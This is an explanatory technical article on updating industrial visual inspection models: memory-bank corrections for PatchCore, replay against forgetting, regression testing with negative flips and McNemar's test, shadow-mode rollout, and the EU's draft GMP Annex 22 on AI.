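After a lighting change, engineers can correct the image features before the detector scores them. The method of Han and colleagues, described earlier, needs at most eight images of good parts taken under the new conditions. At each image position, it calculates the average features μ of these images and the directions in which they differ from one another, which form the columns of a matrix *V*. It then corrects the features *f* of every image at that position:

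$$f' = f - VV^{\top}(f-\mu)$$

This removes the part of *f* − μ that lies along those directions and leaves the rest unchanged. If the eight brackets differ mainly in brightness, the detector will be much less sensitive to brightness at that position. That helps when the lamp is unsteady, but it also weakens the signal from a crack that appears mainly as a dark line.

On two datasets with changed imaging conditions, the correction raised AUROC by an average of 13.8 points across seven detectors. On two datasets without such changes, the effects were small and mixed, so a plant should confirm that conditions have changed before using the correction. The average AUROC still rose when three of the eight images chosen as good were actually defective, but the detectors became worse at locating defects with fewer than three such mistakes.

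Liao and colleagues go further and adjust some of the network's parameters, using unlabelled images from the new conditions. Some of those images may show defects, and if the adjustment makes these look normal, the system could miss similar defects later. To reduce this risk, the method ignores weak matches between new patches and the memory bank, since defects often produce them.

### How memory-bank editing works

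Engineers can correct PatchCore's memory bank without training. Abbas and colleagues built a system in which an inspector only has to label a misjudged image "normal" or "defect". If the image is a false alarm, the system adds all 784 of its patches to the memory bank. Later parts that look the same then match the bank more closely and get lower anomaly scores. When the bank exceeds 12,000 patches, the system randomly discards the excess. After each correction, it recalculates the threshold from the scores of good images.

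Adding patches can also make the detector worse. A new bank entry never moves a part's nearest matches farther away, so every score either falls or stays the same. For example, after an inspector clears a bracket with a drop of oil on it, a bracket with dark corrosion may also score lower. If defective parts' scores fall more than those of good parts, the detector ranks parts less accurately.

Abbas and colleagues therefore added a novelty gate, which admits a patch *p* only if it is far enough from everything already in the bank *M*:

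$$\min_{m \in M} \lVert p - m \rVert_2 > \tau$$

The limit τ is the median of this distance over all patches from the good images available for review, measured before any corrections. If the bank already covers good parts well, few patches pass the gate. On average, 65 of the 784 patches per correction passed for the tile images and 271 for the metal nuts.

### Results on held-out images

The experiment covered all 15 MVTec AD categories. Each of 20 random splits divided a category's test images into a review pool (70%) and a held-out set (30%). In each split, the system made at most 30 corrections using the review pool, and AUROC was then measured on the held-out images. In the table, an asterisk marks a change that was statistically significant after allowing for the 15 categories tested.

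| Category | AUROC before corrections | Change without the gate | Change with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toothbrush | 0.826 | +0.146* | +0.101* |
| Metal nut | 0.900 | +0.098* | +0.089* |
| Zipper | 0.877 | +0.054* | +0.051* |
| Screw | 0.870 | +0.040* | +0.048* |
| Capsule | 0.940 | −0.009 | +0.003 |
| Tile | 0.981 | −0.013* | −0.001 |
| Cable | 0.926 | −0.019 | +0.006 |
| Pill | 0.928 | −0.023* | +0.007 |
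| Transistor | 0.962 | −0.024* | +0.005 |
| Grid | 0.866 | −0.047* | −0.031* |

The other five categories started at 0.99 or higher and barely changed. Without the gate, toothbrush rose from 0.826 to 0.972, but grid, pill, tile and transistor became significantly worse. With the gate, toothbrush reached only 0.927, but only grid still became significantly worse. The gate is therefore a sensible default, but a plant still has to check each product separately. Grid's decline remains unexplained, as the gate admitted about as many patches for grid as for zipper, which improved.

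Corrections helped most where the original bank had too few examples of good parts. The toothbrush bank held only 470 patches from 60 images, so adding a single cleared image could more than double it. One of the toothbrush corrections could raise AUROC by 0.139 on its own, while most of the others had no effect.

The individual results are noisy. Each held-out toothbrush set had about 13 images, only three or four of them good, and the change in AUROC ranged from −0.03 to +0.31 across splits. The 20 splits also reuse the same 42 images, so they are weaker evidence than 20 separate test sets would be.

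A factory would probably need more reviews than reported. A toothbrush session took about 13 reviews, but the system used the correct labels to select only images that the model had misclassified. Inspectors don't know in advance which flags are false, so they would also have to review the correctly flagged defects. To find missed defects, they would have to check accepted parts too.

### Why corrected images are a poor test

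Accuracy on the corrected images can rise even as the detector gets worse on new ones. Once an inspector clears a bracket, the bank contains patches from its photograph. If engineers then test the detector on the same photograph, each patch matches an exact copy in the bank, so the photograph gets a low anomaly score. That score reflects memorisation and doesn't show whether the detector will classify the next bracket correctly.

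In the study, AUROC on the review pool rose even in categories where it fell on held-out images. A plant that tracked only its corrected images would have seen steady improvement in the grid category while the detector was getting worse. In the toothbrush category, where corrections did help, AUROC reached 1.000 on the review pool in every split but averaged 0.972 on held-out images.

The gate makes exact copies less common, but corrected images are still unsuitable for testing, so engineers need to keep some labelled images out of the correction process.

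### Starting from ten good parts

A new production line may have only a few verified good parts. To simulate this, Abbas and colleagues built each bank from ten good images, which left 78 patches after thinning. They then allowed up to 90 corrections with the gate on and compared the results with an uncorrected bank built from all the training images.

Corrections significantly improved scores in 12 of the 15 categories and significantly harmed none. In the 11 categories with a meaningful gap between the small bank's score and the full bank's, corrections closed a median of 66% of the gap. Metal nut rose from 0.677 to 0.927 and toothbrush from 0.732 to 0.904, both above the full bank's scores. Capsule reached only 0.699 after about 80 corrections, compared with 0.940 for the full bank, and screw reached 0.671 after all 90 corrections, compared with 0.870.

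The paper's claim that ten samples plus corrections outperform hundreds of samples without them is too broad. Only four categories scored higher than with the full bank, two of them by no more than 0.003, and the full toothbrush bank was built from 60 images rather than hundreds. With ten good parts and some inspection time, a new line can get a useful detector for some products, but a detector for capsules or screws would still make many errors.

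The gain also comes from having additional correctly labelled images, which would probably have helped just as much during the original training. On toothbrush, adding every good image from the review pool gave an AUROC of 0.974, almost the same as the 0.972 from corrections. The advantage of editing the bank is that a quality engineer can do it on the day parts with a new appearance arrive.

### Corrections for missed defects

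The same approach failed for defects that the detector had missed. When an inspector marked a missed defect, the system found the part's patch that was farthest from the bank and deleted the five bank entries closest to that patch, to raise the scores of similar defects. For toothbrushes, an average of nine such corrections per session lowered AUROC by 0.013, while correcting only false alarms produced the whole gain of 0.146.

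Deleting entries near the patch that had set the score was much worse. In one small test, AUROC fell from 0.811 to about 0.55, no matter how many entries the system deleted at a time. A missed defect scores low because it resembles some legitimate patches, and deleting those patches makes good parts that depend on them look abnormal.

The researchers also tried adding a second bank of patches from confirmed defects, and scored each part by whether it was closer to the good bank or the defect bank. AUROC fell by 0.226 on pill and 0.299 on screw. The defect bank, built from about 28 images, made large areas of normal surface look suspicious, possibly because most patches on a defective part look normal.

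An inspector who finds a cracked bracket that PatchCore accepted can't fix the detector by editing its memory bank. Engineers could instead try different image features or a higher-resolution camera, or train a classifier on cracks. Adding patches also can't help the detector catch incorrectly arranged parts, such as swapped cables.

### One wrong verdict

The study used the dataset's labels to simulate an inspector who was always right, so its results are an upper limit on what real inspectors could achieve with this system.

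If a real inspector clears a defective part, the system can add as many as 784 patches from that part's image to the bank. In a bank that started with 78 patches, that image would supply up to 91% of the entries. Most of the added patches may show ordinary surface, but those that show the defect can cause the system to miss similar defects later. The novelty gate offers little protection because it admits patches that are far from everything in the bank, so defect patches are likely to get through.

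Abbas and colleagues argue that a mature bank is safer because the same mistake would make up only a few per cent of it. This is only partly reassuring because PatchCore compares each patch with its closest matches. If the bank holds enough similar scratch patches, a new scratch can match them even when the bank also holds many thousands of good patches.

With the inspector and queue from the previous section, about 2.3% of the cleared brackets would be defective, so after 30 clearances the chance that the bank contained patches from at least one defective bracket would be about 50%. A second inspector should therefore confirm each clearance before its patches are added, especially when the bank is small. A "cannot tell" decision should add no patches. If the system stores the source image with each patch, engineers can delete all the patches from an image whose label turns out to be wrong.

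### Fine-tuning and forgetting

Fine-tuning continues training a network on new labelled images. Unlike memory-bank editing, it can train a classifier on missed defects, but it changes weights that the network also uses for older parts. If the new images show only dark brackets, the training doesn't penalise errors on light ones. The network may then lose much of its earlier accuracy, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

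The usual protection is replay, also called rehearsal, in which engineers mix old labelled images with the new ones. The network then minimises a combined loss:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1-\lambda}{|N|}\sum_{(x,y)\in N}\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big) + \frac{\lambda}{|R|}\sum_{(x,y)\in R}\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, *N* is the set of new images, and *R* is the set of replayed old ones. The loss on one image, ℓ, is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The coefficient λ sets how much the old images count, and setting λ = 0 gives ordinary fine-tuning.

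Suppose an update would cut the average loss on new brackets from 1.2 to 0.3 but raise it on old ones from 0.1 to 1.4. Without replay, the training loss would include only the new brackets, so it would fall. With replay and λ = 0.5, the combined loss would rise from 0.65 to 0.85, so training would lead to a different update.

The replayed images have to include rare defects. If 1% of the stored bracket images show defects, a random sample of 25 will include none of them about 78% of the time, and the network could lose its ability to detect dents even with replay. Engineers can avoid this by choosing a fixed number of images from each class.

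In *Multi-Level Feature Fusion for Continual Learning in Visual Quality Inspection*, Bauer, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested replay on used parts from car transmissions. They divided the parts into five groups, trained a classifier on the first, and updated it on each of the others in turn. Each update used 1,500 new images and 25, 250 or 1,000 old ones. They compared a method that trained the whole network against a lighter one that froze a pretrained network and trained only a small classifier on features from four of its depths.

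Freezing the network reduced forgetting, compared with training all of it, when there were few old images. With 1,000 old images, training the whole network was slightly better for three of the four network types, by at most one percentage point. A plant that can store many old images therefore has less reason to freeze the network, although freezing also meant training only 2–10% as many parameters for the three larger networks. Using only the frozen network's final features worked badly, perhaps because those features lose detail about edges and rough surfaces.

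Bauer and colleagues also tested each version on the part groups it had not yet been trained on. Average F1 scores ranged from 0.745 to 0.783 with the frozen network and from 0.656 to 0.761 with full training. Both approaches would still require inspectors when a new kind of part arrives.

### Training on the model's own labels

Collecting human labels takes time, so Abbassi and colleagues tested whether a classifier could learn from its own predictions. For the popsicle-stick and glass-bottle lines, they selected training images using the confidence limit and isolation forest described earlier.

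Wrong labels that passed both filters made up 8.9% of all stick images and 5.5% of all bottle images. The paper's claim that under 9% of wrong labels remained comes from these figures. But the filters also removed many correct labels, so on each line about 15% of the labels used for training were wrong. Without the filters, about 24% of the stick labels and 33% of the bottle labels would have been wrong.

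The researchers then fine-tuned each classifier on the new images alone. They used old images to check the training but did not replay them.

| F1 score | Sticks, original images | Sticks, production images | Bottles, original images | Bottles, production images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 93.2% | 45.8% | 93.3% | 76.6% |
| Trained on all production images | 91.7% | 48.8% | 80.2% | 71.4% |
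| Trained on filtered images | 88.0% | 59.7% | 93.8% | 79.1% |

The filters clearly helped on the bottle line, where training on unfiltered data lowered performance on both old and new images. On the stick line, they produced the paper's largest gain, nearly 14 points on production images, but performance on the original images fell about 5 points. This contradicts the paper's claim that the update did not compromise the original results. Replay might have prevented some of the drop.

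The production scores may also be too high, because the researchers tested on the full production set, including images they had used for training. Even so, the updated stick classifier scored 59.7%, far below the 90% the team required on validation images before trying a model in production. The plant still had to repair the damaged ink dispenser.

### Updating one system for many products

Factories keep introducing new products, so one system may need many updates. *InCLAD* (Marcjan, Wilk-Kołodziejczyk and Corizzo, 2026) tested nine anomaly detectors on sequences of products from five industrial datasets. The study trained each detector on defect-free images of one product at a time, and after each product tested it on all the products so far.

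Without protection against forgetting, the average image AUROC was 0.588, not far above chance. With replay, separate stored features for each product, or both, it rose to 0.737, and the average loss of AUROC on earlier products fell from 0.088 to 0.027. In a longer sequence of 27 products from all five datasets, three of the better detectors averaged 0.53 to 0.55 without protection and about 0.79 with it.

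An AUROC of 0.737 is still poor for a production line. The average includes some weak detectors, so forgetting doesn't explain the whole shortfall. The average was 0.764 when the easiest products came first and 0.708 when the hardest did.

For PatchCore, Marcjan and colleagues kept a separate memory bank for each product and scored every image against the bank that matched it best. Adding a product leaves the old banks almost intact, although the researchers compressed them to save space. A factory usually knows which product is on the line and should choose the bank from the production order or a barcode. If the system chooses the best match instead, a bracket that missed the coating step could match the bank for uncoated brackets and pass.

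Complicated methods for preventing forgetting may not be necessary. Weatherly and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge*, compared three such methods with ordinary detectors that used simple replay. The specialised methods were not consistently better.

Weatherly and Lin then built a simpler system with a frozen network and a separate memory bank for each product or condition. It outperformed the other methods in all but one type of test, and could add a new product in under 30 seconds on a small computer suited to a production line. They say it has no forgetting by design, since adding a bank leaves the old ones unchanged, but this holds only if the system picks the right bank for each part.

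To imitate gradual drift, the researchers altered images of magnetic tiles in ten increasingly severe steps, using colour changes, blur, or geometric distortion (rotation and warping). Geometric distortion was the exception, because every method fell to chance level under it. If a camera has moved that much, the plant should put it back rather than update the model.

Gradual change in the product itself is harder to handle. Suppose a worn die leaves a burr that grows by 0.1 mm a month, and inspectors compare each bracket with recent ones. They might accept slightly longer burrs each month, and after ten monthly updates the model would accept a burr 1 mm longer than the original. Measuring burrs against the written limit or a fixed reference part prevents this.

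### Retraining from scratch

Retraining from scratch uses all the old and new labelled images together. It avoids the forgetting that comes from training only on recent parts, and it lets engineers change the image resolution, the network or the list of defect types. It makes most sense after a major change, such as a new camera, or after many small edits to the memory bank.

The plant must have kept the old images, and their labels must still be valid. If the limit for scratches drops from 4 mm to 3 mm, an old bracket with a 3.5 mm scratch and the label "good" would teach the new model the wrong rule. The same problem affects replay. Engineers should relabel such images or leave them out.

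Twenty cracked brackets added to 100,000 good ones have very little effect on the average loss, so engineers may need to give the cracked examples more weight or show them to the network more often. Retraining the network from a different random starting point may also change how it classifies some parts, even if its overall accuracy stays the same.

Rebuilding a PatchCore bank doesn't require training a network, but it can preserve old labelling mistakes. The thinning rule that preserves rare good appearances also tends to keep patches showing a scratch if someone wrongly labelled the scratched bracket "good". Engineers should therefore check unusual patches before rebuilding the bank.

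A rebuild does not have to use much memory. Ferrari and colleagues process the good images in small batches, so the computer never has to hold all their patches at once. They fix the bank before inspection starts and do not present the method as continual learning.

According to Abbas and colleagues, retraining and revalidating a model in regulated manufacturing can take weeks to months, while a correction session on their bank takes 13 to 20 minutes of review. The comparison is fair only if both times include testing, because editing the bank can change as many decisions as retraining the network. An edited bank therefore also needs the release tests covered in the next section.

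### Should the model train on unfamiliar parts?

Abbassi and colleagues retrain on the classifier's own labels and discard images that look unlike the training data. This makes sense because a classifier is often wrong about unfamiliar images, and training on its labels for them would reinforce its errors. Abbas and colleagues use inspectors' labels, and their novelty gate discards patches that look too much like the training data. That suits labels from a competent inspector, which are more reliable, because unfamiliar parts can add information missing from the training data.

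On the bottle line, the filters that discarded unfamiliar images removed most of the bottles with the new open-mark defect. This protected the classifier from nearly random labels but gave it little chance to learn the defect. Abbassi and colleagues acknowledge that repeating such updates would not teach the classifier new defects unlike those in its training data. If a plant applied the same filters to inspectors' labels, it would pay inspectors to judge unfamiliar parts and then discard their labels.

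Retraining may be risky even when the inspectors' labels are correct. Abbassi and colleagues argue that training on very different images can make a model forget the old ones, and that its training settings may not suit the new data. They didn't test this with human labels, so the size of the risk is unknown. Replay and separate memory banks both reduce forgetting, so the risk is a better reason to protect the old data than to discard the new.

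A plant can combine the two approaches by letting the model label familiar images that pass both filters, checking a random sample of those labels, and sending a sample of the discarded images to inspectors. The filters may discard too many images for people to label them all, but if most images in a group share the same new appearance, a few labels may be enough to decide what to do with the group.

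### When to extend the model and when to keep escalating

The right update depends on why the part was unfamiliar and how often similar parts will appear.

| What inspectors find | What to do |
|---|---|
| Good parts with a permanent new appearance | Add them to the memory bank, or to the "good" class with replay |
| A new defect type with enough confirmed examples | Add a class to the classifier and retrain with replay |
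| A new defect type with only a few examples | Save the examples and keep escalating |
| A new product, or different acceptance rules for an existing one | Build a separate bank or model |
| An ageing lamp or a camera that has moved | Repair it, and keep the affected images out of training |
| Borderline parts on which inspectors disagree | Clarify the limit or measure the part, and keep escalating |
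| A rare oddity | Keep escalating |

Separate banks may also help when two versions of a part have different rules. If dark spots are acceptable on painted brackets but not on polished ones, a spot on a polished bracket could match a painted bracket's patch in a shared bank. Separate banks prevent this, but each needs enough good images and its own threshold.

No fixed number of examples justifies a new class. The Philips shaver classifier worked with 10 to 15 real images of each defect plus synthetic ones, but its test was very small. On a bracket line, the first few cracks might all come from the same batch and look nearly identical. Engineers should wait until they have cracks from several batches before adding the class, and keep some of those batches for testing. Until the new class works, the line should keep sending inspectors the brackets that look like the known cracks, along with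 those that fail the novelty test.

Continuing to send unfamiliar parts to inspectors is often cheaper than updating the model. At 0.50 euros per review, an odd stamp that appears twice a month costs 1 euro a month to check, far less than paying an engineer to update and test the model. If 1,000 brackets a day arrive with a new coating, reviewing them costs 500 euros a day, so an update soon saves more than it costs.

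Even after the new coating enters the bank, the plant should keep sending a share of brackets with that coating to inspectors until it has tested the detector on defective ones. The inspectors' labels may show only that sound brackets with this coating are acceptable, not whether the detector can find scratches and cracks under it.

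## Testing and releasing the updated model

An update can fix the errors that prompted it but cause new ones elsewhere. Engineers therefore test a new version on stored images, run it alongside the current model without acting on its decisions, and then let it inspect a small share of production. They keep the old version ready to restore.

### Freezing the candidate and resetting its thresholds

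Engineers first freeze the new version, or candidate, by saving everything that affects its decisions, including the network's weights, the memory bank, the image processing, the thresholds and the software versions. If anyone changes one of these later, the test results will be for a different system.

Each correction in a memory-bank session like those of Abbas and colleagues can produce a different detector, up to 30 per session. A plant could let the quality engineer make the corrections on a copy of the bank, then test the finished copy as one candidate.

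Engineers have to set the thresholds before the freeze because an update changes the scores. Suppose sound brackets scored about 1.0 and faintly scratched ones about 1.5, with the threshold at 1.3. If new patches in the bank lower those scores to 0.8 and 1.2, the old threshold accepts the scratched brackets, although a threshold of 1.0 would still separate the two groups. After retraining a classifier, engineers have to recalibrate its probabilities before applying the cost-based limits for accepting, rejecting and escalating. They also have to recalibrate the novelty test if the features have changed.

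Engineers need labelled parts to tune the candidate model's thresholds, and these parts must be in neither the training data nor the regression set, the fixed set of images on which they test every version. If they tune the thresholds on the regression set, the test results will overstate how well the candidate performs.

### What belongs in the regression set

Most of the test set should be ordinary parts in the same proportions as on the line, so that engineers can measure how many good parts the updated model would flag. These parts are much less useful for measuring missed defects, because at a defect rate of 0.1%, 10,000 ordinary brackets include only about ten defective ones. Engineers therefore need a separate group of confirmed defects. If the model catches 270 of 300, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is about 86% to 93%. Engineers should report the two groups separately,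 since a combined average would reflect an unrealistic defect rate.

Every known escape belongs in the test set too, so its photograph can't go into the training data. Engineers can train on similar defects from the stored images instead. If the plant has only one photograph of a cracked bracket, it is probably more useful for testing, because one example would do little to train a classifier and inspectors can keep checking similar brackets in the meantime.

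The test set needs enough images of each product variant and imaging condition to estimate an error rate for each separately. If the candidate model makes no errors on 30 brackets photographed under a dim lamp, its true error rate under that lamp could still be about 10%, according to the rule of three.

The regression set also needs recent parts that nobody has used for corrections, since accuracy on corrected images is misleading. The random audit is a good source if engineers set some of its parts aside before training. All photographs of a given bracket should go in either the training data or the regression set, not both, because the candidate model may otherwise recognise the bracket from its training photograph.

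Abbassi and colleagues tested their updates on a mixture of original and recent production images. This is sensible, but a single average can hide worse performance on one kind of image. On the popsicle-stick line, the average of the two F1 scores rose by more than four points, even though the score on the original images fell by about five.

### How the set loses its value

A regression set becomes outdated as the plant changes coatings, suppliers and acceptance limits. Engineers should regularly add images of audited parts, relabel images when a limit changes and remove images of products the plant no longer makes. After each revision, they need to run both the current model and the updated model on the new set, because the current model's old score came from different images.

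Reusing the test set makes its results less reliable, even if the production line never changes. Suppose engineers test 20 candidate models that all have a long-run error rate of 1%. On 10,000 images, each would average 100 errors, but if their errors were independent, the best of the 20 would make only about 81 and seem a fifth better through luck alone. Real candidates share many errors, so the effect is usually smaller. Engineers may also look at the failures and collect similar images for training, which gradually tunes the model to the test set.

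A second, sealed set of test images limits both problems. Engineers use the ordinary set during development and the sealed set only to test the final candidate. If the candidate fails and they use the results to improve it, they need new images for the next final test.

### Equal averages and new errors

Suppose the current model and the candidate each make 100 errors on the same 10,000 images.

| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong |
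|---|---|---|
| Current model right | 9,840 | 60 |
| Current model wrong | 60 | 40 |

Both are 99% accurate, but the candidate has fixed 60 old errors and introduced 60 new ones. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls the fixes positive flips and the new errors negative flips. The negative flip rate is the share of all *N* test images that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong:

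$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big(\hat{y}_i^{\text{new}} \neq y_i,\ \hat{y}_i^{\text{old}} = y_i\big)$$

Here *y<sub>i</sub>* is the correct label, and the indicator **1** equals 1 when both conditions hold. The rate in this example is 0.6%. It cannot exceed the new model's error rate, so it looks small whenever that model is accurate. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022), which deals with language models, therefore divides it by that error rate to get the negative flip impact. This is 60% here, because the old model would have avoided 60 of the new model's 100 errors.

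The harm depends on which errors the update fixes and which it introduces. At the costs used earlier, if all 60 fixed errors were false rejects and all 60 new errors were escapes, the update would save 600 euros in scrapped brackets and add 30,000 euros in escape costs.

An updated model can make negative flips, which are errors on samples the old model classified correctly, because training minimises the average error and, as *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out, places no constraint on how the model treats any particular sample. Negative flips can occur even when the new model has trained on more labelled data than the old one, and *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) uses the negative flip rate to measure them in that case.

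### A paired test

To compare the two models, engineers need only the images on which one is right and the other wrong. Let *b* be the number of fixes and *c* the number of new errors. If the models are equally accurate, each of these images is as likely to be a fix as a new error, like the toss of a coin. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

A value above about 2 or below about -2 would be unusual for equally accurate models. If there are few flips, engineers should calculate the coin-toss probability exactly.

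Suppose errors fall from 100 to 80. This is much stronger evidence of an improvement if the candidate fixed 25 errors and introduced 5 than if it fixed 60 and introduced 40. A split at least as uneven would occur by chance about 0.03% of the time in the first case and 5.7% in the second.

In the CERN update from the first section, the retrained model made about 21 fewer false flags, but the published totals don't show how many it removed and how many it added. If it removed 30 and added 9, the improvement is almost certainly real, but if it removed 80 and added 59, the exact probability is about 9% and the evidence is much weaker.

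The test compares only totals, so it won't detect a problem if the candidate fixes 60 errors and introduces 60 new ones. Engineers should run it separately on good parts, defective parts, and each important variant. Someone should also look at every defective part that the candidate newly accepts, since there will usually be few and some may be mislabeled. A plant might allow no new misses on dangerous defects but a small number on cosmetic ones.

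Some flips come only from the randomness of training. To find out how many, engineers can retrain the current model on its existing data from a different random starting point and count the flips. If that alone produces 50 flips, the new labels did not cause most of the 60 in the example.

### Ways to reduce negative flips

One method, focal distillation, trains the new network to stay close to the old one where the old one was right. It adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

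$$L = \sum_i \ell\big(f_{\text{new}}(x_i), y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_i w_i\, D\big(f_{\text{old}}(x_i), f_{\text{new}}(x_i)\big)$$

*D* measures how far the two networks' outputs differ on image *x<sub>i</sub>*, and the weight *w<sub>i</sub>* is larger if the old network classified that image correctly. Raising the coefficient λ strengthens the penalty, which prevents more negative flips but can also prevent fixes, because faint scratches that the old network missed may look much like the harmless marks it correctly accepted. The penalty applies only to training images, so it doesn't directly prevent negative flips on parts that those images don't represent.

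Averaging several networks in an ensemble reduces the flips that come from random starting points, because the result depends less on any one network. Five networks need about five times the computation of one, but the ensemble in the Philips shaver study would still be fast enough for a line that makes a bracket every 1.7 seconds.

The plant can also run both models and send their disagreements to an inspector. In the example, the inspector would review 120 of every 10,000 brackets, for a total of 60 euros. The remaining errors would be the 40 that both models make, plus any mistakes by the inspector, compared with 100 for either model alone. On a line making 50,000 brackets a day, the reviews would take ten hours a day, so this may be practical for a few weeks after an update but not permanently.

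### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the updated model scores live parts while the current model still makes the decisions. This tests how the updated model handles the latest lighting, dust and parts, which stored images can't show.

*How AI vision systems can succeed with human input* (Bibireala, 2021) describes a similar sequence for a plant's first model. Inspectors initially make every decision while the model runs in the background. The model then proposes decisions for them to confirm, and finally it decides the high-confidence cases alone. The article was written by an engineer at Landing AI, which sells such systems, and gives no measurements of how well the sequence works.

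To test an update, inspectors can concentrate on parts where the current and updated models disagree. If the models disagree on 600 brackets a day, an inspector could judge a random 200 without knowing which model made which decision. If the updated model is right on 130 of them, it is probably right on 58% to 72% of all the disagreements. This sample excludes defects that both models accept, so the random audit also has to continue.

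Engineers can also use shadow mode to forecast the review load. Suppose the current model escalates 2% of brackets, or 1,000 a day, and the candidate would have escalated 310 of 10,000. Inspectors would then receive about 1,550 brackets a day. At one minute each, reviewing them would take nearly 26 hours of inspectors' time instead of 17. The plant would have to find more inspectors or narrow the range of scores that it escalates. Changing the limits of that range creates a new candidate, so engineers must repeat the tests that depend on those limits. They should also check the forecast for the busiest hour.

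A week in shadow mode may not include a rare variant or a change of supplier. It also doesn't test what happens when the line acts on the candidate model's decisions, such as whether the software sends each signal in time to divert the right part.

### A small share of production, and a way back

The candidate model might next make the decisions on 5% of parts, or 2,500 brackets a day. If it misses one extra defective bracket per 1,000, that adds about 2.5 missed defects a day, compared with 50 in a full release. Assigning brackets at random gives a fairer comparison than using the candidate only on the night shift, when the parts and inspectors may differ. If the equipment can't switch models from part to part, engineers can alternate models between short production runs.

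The team should decide beforehand what will stop the release. With a normal review rate of 2%, the candidate should escalate about 50 of its 2,500 brackets a day, and a count above 71 would be more than three standard deviations above that. If the true rate rose to 3%, the count would exceed 71 on about two days in three. This check wouldn't detect too many escapes, so the audit needs to sample more of the candidate's accepted parts than usual. A 1% sample would cover only about 25 a day.

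To restore the old version, the plant needs the old model, thresholds and image processing. If the model uses a memory bank, engineers need a full copy of the bank from before the update. Abbas and colleagues' system randomly discards entries once the bank is full, so removing the new patches would not bring back the discarded ones. Staff should practise restoring the old version before they need to.

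Restoring the old model does not recheck parts that the new one has already accepted. If the plant stores the model version with each part number, it can find those parts and inspect them again. It should also avoid replacing the camera and the model at the same time, because the old model may not work with the new camera's pictures.

### The European draft for medicines

Pharmaceutical plants have to document much of this procedure for regulatory inspectors. The European Union is preparing an annex on artificial intelligence to its guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules for making medicines. The European Commission developed the 2025 draft, *Annex 22*, with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a group of regulators.

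The draft applies to models that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, so it would cover a model that accepts or rejects tablets. It allows only static models, which do not change during use. Plants should not use models that "continuously and automatically learn" in these applications. Engineers could still retrain a model on inspectors' decisions and release it as a new static version. A bank that changes after each correction on the running line seems to fall outside what the draft allows, even though a person makes every correction.

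The model must also give the same output whenever it receives the same input. The Bayesian network in the shaver study, as described, would not meet this requirement because it draws random weights for each pass, but an ordinary ensemble with fixed weights could.

Under the draft, the system should log a confidence score for each prediction during testing, where applicable. Plants should also consider marking a result "undecided" if its confidence is very low, which would make human fallback part of the rules. Separately, they should monitor whether incoming data stay within the range the model was designed for, but the draft doesn't require a novelty test on every part.

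The draft's rules on test data are stricter than many factories' practice. The data must cover common and rare variations and include enough examples in each subgroup. Verifying the labels may require several experts, validated equipment or laboratory tests. The draft discourages AI-generated test images. People who develop the model should have no access to test data split off before training, and the plant must record when and how often it uses the test data. If someone who may have seen the test data has to help with training, they must work alongside a colleague who hasn't.

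The draft requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so a plant replacing manual inspection must first measure its inspectors' performance. The comparison uses overall measures, with separate criteria for subgroups where appropriate. The draft does not require counting negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. A candidate that fixes 60 errors and introduces 60 new ones could therefore pass unless the subgroup results revealed the problem.

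### Human review under the draft

A plant can test a model less thoroughly if an operator makes the final decision, but it then has to define the operator's responsibility, monitor the operator's performance and keep records. For critical processes, the operator may have to check every output. At one minute per part, checking a day's output of 50,000 parts would take more than 800 hours, so this arrangement suits small batches or an escalation queue better than a fast line.

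Checking outputs one at a time can also miss a pattern. *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a Pharmaceutical Online column by the compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari, describes a tool that rated the risk of manufacturing incidents from written reports. Staff approved each rating because it looked plausible. They didn't notice that one packaging site never received a high rating until they compared several months of results by site. The tool had been trained on data from a sterile manufacturing site and relied on words that rarely appeared in the packaging reports. A visual model could fail in the same way on one product variant, so shadow-mode results need to be broken down by variant.

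The rules may still change. In February, the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) reported about 1,300 comments on the draft annex and expected to publish the final text by the end of the year. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting put publication in early 2027 instead, and the annex was still a draft when Bhandari's column appeared in November.

EMA is also discussing the exclusion of models that learn in use. According to *Good manufacturing practice*, its page about a workshop on the annex, the agency asked experts how the rules could accommodate adaptive models and what validation these would need. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists separate sessions on those models and on validation over a system's lifetime. The agency has not announced a decision.

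### How often is an update worth its validation?

The draft requires a plant to document any change to the model, the system or the physical parts it inspects, and to decide whether to retest. The plant must fully justify a decision not to retest.

A simple calculation shows how the cost of validation affects the best schedule. Suppose each release costs *V* euros to validate, and the daily cost of false rejects, escapes and reviews rises by *g* euros for every day since the last update. With an update every *T* days, the average daily cost is

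$$C(T) = \frac{V}{T} + \frac{gT}{2}, \qquad T_{\text{best}} = \sqrt{\frac{2V}{g}}$$

The table uses *g* = 10 euros.

| Cost of validating one release | Best interval between updates | Average cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 euros | 20 days | 200 euros |
| 20,000 euros | 63 days | 632 euros |
| 200,000 euros | 200 days | 2,000 euros |

A hundredfold increase in the validation cost *V* makes the best interval only ten times as long, because losses also accumulate while the plant waits. The formula assumes that each update removes the whole accumulated loss. If updates also bring negative flips, the plant should update less often. Automated tests, a prepared test plan and a well-kept regression set reduce *V* for every later release.

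Many changes are sudden, and whether an update is worthwhile then depends on how long the change will last. If an update saves the 500 euros a day spent on reviewing brackets with a new coating and costs 20,000 euros to validate, it pays for itself after 40 days of use. If the supplier will return to the old coating in a month, continued review is cheaper. If validation takes six weeks, the plant will still spend 21,000 euros on reviews before the new model can take over.

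If the model accepts parts with a newly discovered defect, those parts could keep escaping during a six-week wait for the updated model. The plant can't rely on the usual escalation rule during that time, because the model doesn't flag these parts. It needs a temporary check that catches the defect without the model, such as a gauge measurement or manual inspection of every part. If neither is possible, it should stop shipping the product.
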